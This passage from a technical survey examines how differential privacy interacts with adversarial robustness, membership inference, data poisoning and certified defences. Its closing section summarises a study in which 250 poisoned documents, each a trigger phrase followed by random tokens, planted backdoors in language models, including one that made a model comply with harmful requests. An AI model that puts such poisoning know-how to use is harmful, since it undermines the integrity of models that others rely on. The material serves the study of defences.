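A large generalisation gap is also a privacy problem, because the model treats training images differently from new ones. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, measured how much adversarial training helps an attacker recognise training images. Their attack classifies an image as a training image if the model's confidence in the correct label exceeds a threshold. It uses either the original image or a version altered by PGD. They chose the threshold that worked best, and half the images they tested were training images, so random guessing would be right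 50 per cent of the time. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Dataset | Attack accuracy, undefended model | Attack accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy on training images | Robust accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 75.7 | 96.1 | 46.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 57.1 | 64.5 | 96.9 | 68.1 |
| Yale Face | 55.9 | 68.8 | 99.0 | 77.6 |

The last two columns explain most of the leakage. Consider an even simpler attack, which guesses "training image" whenever the model still gives the right label after PGD. Its accuracy is

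1/2 + (robust training accuracy − robust test accuracy)/2.

This gives 74.7 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 64.4 per cent for Fashion-MNIST, almost as high as with the best thresholds. For Yale Face it gives only 60.7 per cent, so the exact confidence values reveal considerably more there.

Other experiments on CIFAR-10 support this explanation. The attack's accuracy was 76 per cent when Song and colleagues perturbed all the training images and 67 per cent when they perturbed only half. Reducing r to 2/255 also lowered the accuracy to 67 per cent. They then removed a few training images at a time and retrained the model. Its confidence on the removed images changed more under adversarial training than under ordinary training, which directly indicates lower stability.

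Training on a proven upper bound for the worst-case loss, instead of the loss that PGD finds, gave mixed results. The attack was 76 per cent accurate against one such model for Yale Face, the highest accuracy for that dataset. On Fashion-MNIST the attack hardly beat guessing, but only because the models had failed to fit their training data and so behaved alike on training and test images. Song and colleagues also found increased leakage from a classifier with PixelDP's noise layer, which does not protect training records.

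The increase in leakage is not inevitable. On Fashion-MNIST, Song and colleagues added a penalty that makes the network's outputs for original and altered images follow similar distributions. Robust test accuracy rose from 68 to 79 per cent, and attack accuracy fell from 64.5 to 51.5 per cent, below that for the undefended model. Ordinary test accuracy fell from 91 to 87 per cent. Early stopping would probably help too, because the robust test accuracy of Song and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, 47 per cent, is close to the 49 per cent that Rice and colleagues' model had at the end of training, after it had overfitted.

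### Can adversarial training be private by itself?

He, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict these attacks, namely that adversarial training with SGD is already differentially private. They add no noise to the gradients, and rely instead on the randomness in the choice of each batch. Their proof assumes that a batch's gradient follows a Laplace distribution with a fixed scale b, centred on the gradient for the whole dataset. If G is the length of the longest gradient that any example can have, the Laplace mechanism then gives each step

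ε = 2G/(nb),

and composition gives the total over all steps. Adversarial training usually makes G larger. He and colleagues call the ratio between G in adversarial training and G in ordinary training the "robustified intensity". It rises with r, so their formula implies that a more robust model is less private.

Real batches cannot satisfy this assumption exactly. If a batch contains a single record, the step reveals the gradient of a randomly chosen record, which is very similar to publishing a random record, and pure DP rules that out. With larger batches, a dataset can still produce only finitely many batch gradients. Replacing a record generally makes some of them impossible and creates new ones, and for these gradients the ratio of probabilities under the two datasets is infinite.

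He and colleagues support the assumption with histograms of gradient values from ordinary training, which resemble a Laplace distribution. But a similar shape is not enough for DP. If it were, ordinary training would be private too, with an even smaller ε. The theorem therefore describes an idealised algorithm with real Laplace noise and gives no guarantee for adversarial training as people use it. He and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are more informative. Membership inference became more accurate as the robustified intensity rose, which agrees with the results of Song and colleagues.

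### Adversarial examples against private models

Conversely, *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) examines how DP-SGD affects test-time robustness. DP-SGD clips each example's gradient to length at most C and adds noise of standard deviation σC. The paper compares a small network trained on MNIST with DP-SGD, at ε below 5, to the same network trained without it. On unaltered images, the private network was 96.5 per cent accurate and the non-private one 99.1 per cent. When PGD could change every pixel by up to 0.1, accuracy fell to 60.9 per cent for the private network and 80.4 per cent for the non-private one, so the gap grew from less than 3 points to almost 20.

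The private network also did worse without an adversary. On a version of MNIST with about 30 kinds of distortion, such as blur and fog, its average accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 90.7 per cent for the ordinary network. When only the brightness changed, the figures were 27.6 and 96.7 per cent. These distortions do not depend on the model, so the private network's weakness cannot be only an artefact of PGD.

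PGD can also err in the other direction and make a fragile model look robust. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained two different networks on MNIST with many combinations of C and σ. Against some private models with a large C and a lot of noise, PGD stopped making progress after about ten steps and left some images correctly classified. Boenisch and colleagues found that many gradients in these models were zero and others extremely large, which gave PGD little useful information. In this situation, known as gradient masking, adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead to them. An earlier study had taken such plateaus in PGD's progress as evidence that DP-SGD can improve robustness.

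They used the boundary attack to find such examples, which needs only the predicted labels. It starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves step by step towards the original while keeping the label wrong. For one model with σ = 2 and C = 10, the attack succeeded on 98 per cent of images with changes of size 1 in the 2-norm, compared with only 19 per cent for the same network trained without DP.

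A third method, the Carlini–Wagner attack, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. It can also make a private model look more robust than it is. Against a model with σ = 2 and C = 7, it needed changes of size 1.82 to fool the model on every image, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary network. But the boundary attack fooled the private model on 83 per cent of images with changes of size 1.

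The Carlini–Wagner results for other settings help separate the effects of clipping and noise. The table gives the 2-norm size of the change that the attack needed to succeed on every image, so larger numbers suggest more robustness.

| Training | First network (LeNet) | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| C = 1, no noise | 1.11 | 1.41 |
| C = 1, σ = 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
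| C = 10, no noise | 1.12 | 1.38 |
| C = 10, σ = 1.3 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The two settings with σ = 1.3 have the same ε, because ε does not depend on C, yet one is much more fragile than the other. Raising C from 1 to 10 makes the noise ten times as large, but the clipped gradients grow by less if many were shorter than 10 before clipping. The harm therefore seems to come from noise that is large relative to the gradients, not from privacy itself. An experiment by Tursynbek and colleagues fits this explanation. They lowered C without lowering the noise, which also made the noise larger relative to the gradients, and the models became less robust.

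### How the choice of settings changes the answer

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that earlier studies used unsuitable settings. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with ε = 2, starting from a network pretrained on public images. They scaled every example's gradient to the same length, which has the same effect as a very small C, and varied the learning rate. The attack was PGD with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. The table shows accuracies, in per cent, for the models with the best ordinary accuracy and those with the best robust accuracy.

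| Model | Learning rate | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-private, most accurate | 1/2 | 94.6 | 55.9 |
| Private, most accurate | 1/2 | 92.7 | 27.0 |
| Non-private, most robust | 1/16 | 94.3 | 79.6 |
| Private, most robust | 1/64 | 89.5 | 81.0 |

The private model is half as robust as the non-private one when both are tuned for ordinary accuracy. If they are tuned for robustness instead, the private model is slightly ahead, although it makes almost twice as many errors on unaltered images. High learning rates also made the non-private models fragile, so this effect is not specific to DP. Bu and Zhang report larger advantages for private models against stronger attacks, including a 16-point lead when every pixel can change by up to 4/255.

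They use a simple model of two classes to explain how clipping might help. Each image has two features, which average −1 in the negative class and 1 in the positive class, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.8 respectively. A linear classifier adds up the features and compares the sum with a cut-off. Without an adversary, the best cut-off is −1.09, much closer to the compact negative class. If an attacker can shift each feature by 0.5, the best cut-off rises to −0.41.

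In ordinary training, the examples with the largest gradients are mostly outliers from the spread-out class, and they push the cut-off towards the compact class. Clipping limits their influence, much as Huber's estimator limits the influence of outliers on a mean. Bu and Zhang prove that for every cut-off above −1.09, there is an attack size against which that cut-off is the best possible. So if clipping keeps the cut-off above −1.09, the private classifier is optimally robust to attacks of some particular size.

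The argument does not show where the cut-off will end up. If clipping gives all gradients the same length and the classes are equally common, the gradients from the two classes cancel out wherever the cut-off is, so training could stop anywhere. The analysis also leaves out the noise and lets the classifier learn only the cut-off.

The studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Tursynbek et al. and Boenisch et al. trained MNIST networks with DP from random starting weights, whereas Bu and Zhang started from a pretrained network, which needs less private training. The PGD attack on MNIST could change each pixel by 0.1, about thirteen times the 2/255 in the CIFAR-10 table. The figures in that table come from PGD, which gradient masking can defeat, so a test with the boundary attack would be useful. Even so, the results within each study vary enough to rule out a general answer,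 because models with the same ε can be robust or fragile.

### Training for both properties

Adversarial training and DP-SGD can be combined without increasing ε. The worst perturbation of each training image depends only on that image and the current weights, which are already the output of a private computation. If the algorithm clips the gradient for each perturbed image to length C, a single record can change each update by no more than it could in ordinary DP-SGD.

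Certified robustness needs something more, because randomized smoothing works well only if the network can classify noisy images. Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, show that standard DP training does not produce strong certificates. Their method, DP-CERT, trains on K noisy copies of each image as well as the original. Clipping each copy separately would let one person's image change an update by up to (K + 1)C, and with K = 3 the noise would have to be four times as large for the same ε. DP-CERT instead processes each image as follows:

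1. Compute the gradients for the original and its K copies.
2. Average these gradients.
3. Clip the average to length C.
4. Add the result to those for the other images in the batch, and add the usual noise.

One image contributes at most C no matter how many copies it has, so extra copies take more computing time but don't weaken the privacy guarantee. The copies can be adversarial examples instead of images with random noise.

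Anyone can apply randomized smoothing to the finished network without changing ε, because smoothing is post-processing. The noise in the gradients affects the certified radius only indirectly, by making the network less accurate, so that it labels noisy copies of an image correctly less often. The radius of 0.64 in the earlier smoothing example would be the same for a network trained with ε = 2, as long as it classified 90 per cent of the noisy copies correctly.

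Earlier methods for obtaining both guarantees were more complicated. According to Wu and colleagues, Phan and colleagues combined PixelDP with a version of DP-SGD that adds different amounts of noise to different weights. In later work, they first trained a separate network to reconstruct the images privately. Tang and colleagues instead trained a private denoiser to clean up images for an existing classifier. Wu and colleagues found these extra components unnecessary. On CIFAR-10, DP-CERT achieved up to 2.5 times the certified accuracy of the best earlier method at the same level of privacy. Wu and colleagues also found that the certified radius tends to be larger for images around which the network has a smaller local Lipschitz constant, and that DP-CERT lowers these constants.

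Private training also puts a formal limit on the leakage that adversarial training can cause, but the limit is loose at typical values of ε. The limit of 88 per cent for ε = 2, mentioned earlier, is well above the 75.7 per cent that Song and colleagues achieved on CIFAR-10 against a model with no privacy protection. Ruling out their result would require an ε below about 1.1.

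## Poisoned training data

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change a trained model, even when an adversary controls that record. Private training therefore gives some protection against data poisoning.

### What group privacy certifies

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) derives a guarantee against poisoning from group privacy. The attacker knows the training data and the algorithm, but not the random noise, and may change up to k records in any way. A cost function measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, for example its distance from a target model. If the cost is never negative and training satisfies pure ε-DP, the attack cannot reduce the average cost below e^(−kε) times its value on clean data. At ε = 0.1, an attacker must change at least seven records to halve the average cost.

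If the cost is never positive, its average can grow in size by a factor of at most e^(kε). Suppose the cost is −1 when the model mislabels a particular test input and 0 otherwise. Then

Pr[wrong label after k changes] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[wrong label on clean data].

This is the inequality that makes private estimators robust, applied to a single prediction. If a task has two classes and private training gives a test input the right label with probability 0.9, then changing k training records can raise the wrong label's probability to at most 0.1·e^(kε). The right label is guaranteed to stay more likely while this bound is below 0.5, so k must be below (ln 5)/ε, or 1.61/ε. With ε = 0.1, the prediction is certified against up to 16 changed records. With ε = 2, it isn't certified against any, because a single change could raise the probability of the wrong label from 0.1 to 0.74.

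The certificate applies to the label that training produces most often, and finding that label requires training many models. If 900 of 1,000 models predict the right label, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of a wrong label is below 0.139, so the certificate covers 12 records instead of 16. Under simple composition, publishing all 1,000 models would raise ε from 0.1 to 100, but the poisoning certificate depends only on the guarantee for each individual model.

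A small δ hardly changes these numbers. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the certificate still covers 16 records. But Ma and colleagues point out that only pure DP prevents an attacker from reducing a positive cost to zero. In the example, the guarantee with δ = 10⁻⁶ would allow 115 changes to eliminate the right label.

They also attacked two private learners, output perturbation and objective perturbation, by choosing records to alter and then adjusting their features by gradient descent. The attacks worked with enough altered records but did less damage than the theory allows. One reason may be that the general bound is loose, as it was for stability. For the hospital's logistic regression at ε = 1, group privacy certifies a label predicted with probability 0.9 against only one changed record. A direct calculation gives a much better result. Replacing k records moves the weights by at most 0.02k, and the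 noise in the score of an input of length 1 has a standard deviation of 0.14. A probability of 0.9 therefore means that the score without noise is about 0.183. Nine replacements can lower it by at most 0.18, so the most common label stays the same.

### Adversarial users in federated learning

In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to many users, who train it on their own data and return only their updates, which the server averages. A malicious user can return any update. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which the server clips each update and adds noise. Neighbouring datasets here differ in everything one user contributes, so the guarantee covers a user who poisons all their data or multiplies their update by 50.

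Their certificate is the PixelDP condition with users in place of pixels. If F_A and F_B are the expected scores of the two leading labels, the prediction is safe against any number of malicious users below

(1/(2ε)) · ln[(F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, this gives 10 instead of 16. The formula bounds the fall in one score and the rise in the other separately, without using the fact that two classes' scores add up to 1.

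With the scores fixed, a smaller ε certifies the model against more malicious users. But it also requires more noise, which brings the scores closer together. In experiments with 200 users and two classes of MNIST digits, Xie and colleagues could certify the model against the largest number of malicious users, about four, at ε = 0.63, where it was still 97 per cent accurate on clean data. The best ε was 0.15 for telling aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10 and 0.22 for classifying the sentiment of tweets. Below these values, reducing ε further lowered the number of malicious users the model could be certified against.

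The MNIST result is close to the maximum the formula allows. Their δ was 0.0029, so even a model that always gave the right label could be certified against only four users at ε = 0.63. At ε = 0.1 the maximum would be 18, but the extra noise makes such confident predictions unrealistic. Uneven data also reduced the number of users the model could be certified against, because it made the shared model less accurate. Their other measure, the lowest value to which an attack can reduce the attacker's objective, did improve steadily with stronger privacy.

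### Privacy profiles and backdoors

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. The attacker changes both the training data and the test input, so a certificate must account for DP-SGD and test-time noise together. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines the two through privacy profiles.

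The privacy profile of an algorithm is a function δ(ε) that gives, for every value of ε, the smallest δ for which the algorithm satisfies (ε,δ)-DP. For example, the mechanism that publishes one of n records at random has δ(ε) = 1/n for every ε ≥ 0. If an event has probability p on the original data, then its probability on the altered data is at least

e^(−ε)·(p − δ(ε)),

and one may use whichever ε gives the highest value. The profile contains the same information as the trade-off curve of f-DP, but it is easier to compute for a series of different steps. The privacy loss of a step is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of its outcome under the two inputs. Losses add up across steps, so software can calculate the distribution of the total numerically.

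The paper's CIFAR-10 settings show how much a profile can improve on a single ε and δ. DP-SGD made eight passes through the data, with noise of three times the clipping length and batches of about 128 out of 50,000 images. The normal approximation used earlier for VaultGemma gives μ = 0.049 for one added or removed image, which corresponds to ε = 0.16 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The table gives the approximate number of added or removed images that each method certifies.

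| Probability of the predicted label | Group privacy, one ε and δ | Whole profile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 26 |
| 0.99 | 24 | 47 |

Suppose the attacker can also add a trigger with a 2-norm of 0.5, and the classifier adds noise with standard deviation 0.5 to the test image. If the label still has probability 0.9 with this noise, the certificate covers about 16 changed training images instead of 26.

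Counting additions and removals separately makes the certificate tighter. Suppose a label starts with probability 0.7, removing a record can eliminate outcomes with a total probability of 0.2, and adding one has the opposite effect.

- A removal can at worst eliminate outcomes that have this label. The remaining probabilities grow to fill the gap, which leaves the label with 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.
- An addition can at worst give 0.2 to new outcomes with another label. This leaves 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56.

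The label keeps its majority in both cases. A single profile for both kinds of change must use the larger δ at each ε, and it allows the probability to fall to 0.5, though neither kind of change can lower it that far. For R changes, the framework therefore checks every combination of additions and removals and uses the worst one.

The paper also corrects a 2023 analysis by Liu and colleagues. Changing r records can move the sum of the clipped gradients r times as far as changing one record can, but their proof assumed it could move the sum no farther. For ten changed records, the noise is therefore effectively ten times smaller than the proof assumed.

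On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new method certified higher accuracy for DP-SGD than the earlier approach, which used Rényi divergence. The paper plots certified accuracy against the number of changed records, with and without a test-time perturbation. Certified accuracy decreases with more passes through the data because each pass gives a poisoned record more influence. The method requires training many private models to estimate how often each label occurs.

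### Partitioning the data and voting

Deep partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, is a simpler defence that requires no privacy. It uses a fixed rule to divide the records into groups, trains one model on each group and takes a majority vote. Adding or removing a record affects only one model, so it changes at most one vote. If 100 models vote 90 to 10, the majority survives 39 additions or removals, because 51 votes still beat 49. Replacing a record can affect two groups, so the same majority may survive only 19 replacements.

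*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* describes this vote with a privacy profile. Picking one of the N models at random satisfies DP with ε = 0 and δ = R/N for R changes. Such a δ would be useless for privacy, as in the example of publishing a random record, but it works for certifying a vote. The profile also allows adding test-time noise. With the same trigger and noise as before, and a vote that is still 90 to 10 on noisy images, the certificate falls from 39 additions or removals to 13.

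Using more groups reduces the share of the vote that each poisoned record affects, but it also leaves each model with less data. In an MNIST experiment with altered labels, Levine and Feizi used 3,000 models, so each had about 20 of the 60,000 labels. Even a unanimous vote could tolerate at most 1,499 altered labels, or 2.5 per cent of the data. Training took about 20 hours in total.

### Bounding every model that training could reach

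Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, certify a single model instead. They calculate a range for each weight that is certain to contain its final value, whatever the attacker does within a stated limit:

1. Start with the initial weights, which are known exactly.
2. For each example in the batch, calculate the range of gradients that it could produce for any weights within the current ranges.
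3. For each weight, assume that the attacker has altered the n examples that would affect it most, and calculate the smallest and largest possible updates.
4. Apply these updates to the ends of the weight's range, and repeat with the next batch.

A prediction is certified if the predicted class has the highest score for every combination of weights within the final ranges. This certificate is deterministic, but it applies only if the initial weights, data order and training settings stay the same.

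Training typically takes less than twice as long with this calculation, but the ranges can be far too wide because step 3 lets the attacker choose different examples for each weight and the ranges ignore relationships between weights. With 128 records, 10 weights and one altered label, the widths of the final ranges added up to 340. An exact optimisation over the whole training run reduced this to 15, but it took 54 minutes instead of two seconds and is impractical for large networks.

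On MNIST, the fast version certified predictions against altered labels in seconds, after the researchers reduced each image to 32 features. The 3,000-model vote gave stronger guarantees in every case tested. The fast version did better when Sosnin and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network on retinal scans. Each batch contained 6,000 scans, half from a disease category the network had not been trained on before. About 600 scans per batch had to be mislabelled before the certified accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before retraining. But this network was very vulnerable to altered test images. Even without poisoning, a change of 0.009 per pixel was enough to reduce certified accuracy below 50 per cent.

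### Unlearning and private prediction

The same ranges can cover the removal of records, which matters when people ask a company to delete their data. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular records from a trained model. Exact unlearning must produce the same model as retraining without those records. Certified unlearning, in a definition Sosnin and colleagues attribute to Guo and colleagues, only requires a proved limit on the statistical distance between the unlearned model and a retrained one. DP training automatically provides such a limit, but usually makes the model considerably less accurate. SISA, another method, divides the data among several models, as in partition voting, and retrains only those that used the deleted records.

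Abstract Gradient Training can certify that a prediction would stay the same if any n records were removed and the model retrained. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that if every prediction had such a certificate, a company could keep its model online until it had received n deletion requests. But the weights would not change, and an attacker who obtains the exact weights may be able to recover a record even if it hardly affects any prediction, as the logistic regression example showed.

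Poisoning certificates can also be used to make predictions private, which reverses the argument from privacy to robustness. Suppose a certificate guarantees that replacing any n training examples cannot change a model's answer, which is either 0 or 1. The answer's smooth sensitivity is then at most e^(−ξn), so it is small when n is large, as it is for a median that takes many replacements to move. With ξ = ε/6, adding Cauchy noise with scale 6/ε times this bound gives pure ε-DP for the answer. For ε = 1 and n = 50, this noise changes the answer in about 0.09 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent for Laplace noise based on the global sensitivity of 1.

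This improvement depends on the test input. Near the decision boundary, n is close to zero and the certificate provides no improvement. In three classification tasks, the method nearly matched the accuracy without noise at values of ε up to ten times smaller than those needed with global sensitivity. As with other private releases, ε grows with the number of answers.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

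These certificates all cover small numbers of records, at most a few hundred in most of the examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) shows that a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack aimed to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

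The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the data in experiments where the trigger made a model switch from English to German or made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. In the German experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

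These results are consistent with robust statistics, in which contaminating a fraction η of the data shifts a good estimate of a mean by about η. A backdoor hardly affects a model's average performance, because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so a guarantee about average error does not rule out a backdoor.

DP covers behaviour on a rare trigger because it applies to every set of outputs, but the guarantee is useful only when few records are poisoned. For 250 records at ε = 2, group privacy allows the probability of an outcome to grow by a factor of e^500, or about 10^217, which is effectively no limit. Certifying a prediction with probability 0.9 in the two-class example against 250 poisoned records would require ε below 0.0064. VaultGemma's approximate Gaussian curve gives no useful limit either. Its parameter of 0.06 for one sequence becomes about 15 for 250, which would allow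 a one-in-a-million response to become almost certain. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, more than one VaultGemma sequence holds, so 250 of them would fill more than 250 sequences and weaken the guarantee further.

The missing guarantee does not show that 250 documents would plant a backdoor in VaultGemma. Group privacy gives an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve, and the attacks by Ma and colleagues achieved much less than that limit allows. Souly and colleagues trained their models without DP, so their results do not show how DP-SGD would affect the attack. Clipping would limit each poisoned sequence's influence on an update, and in experiments by Ramesh and colleagues, private training prevented GPT-2 from learning facts it would otherwise have learned.

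There is also reason to think an attack could succeed. VaultGemma uses each sequence in about five steps, so 250 sequences could contribute about 1,300 clipped gradients. If these all had the maximum length C and pointed in the same direction, their sum would be almost seven times the standard deviation of the total noise in that direction. Real gradients would not align perfectly, so their sum would be smaller, and only an experiment with a privately trained model could show how much smaller.

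A certificate against 250 sequences may be more achievable than one would expect from the factor of 10^217. Under the same Gaussian approximation, increasing VaultGemma's noise from 0.614 to about 3.3 times the clipping length would certify a prediction that the model makes with probability 0.9 across training runs. But the noisier model would be less accurate, and estimating that probability would require training it many times. Partition voting would need at least 501 models, even if they all agreed. If 501 models split the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model in the experiments, each would have only about 0.5 billion.
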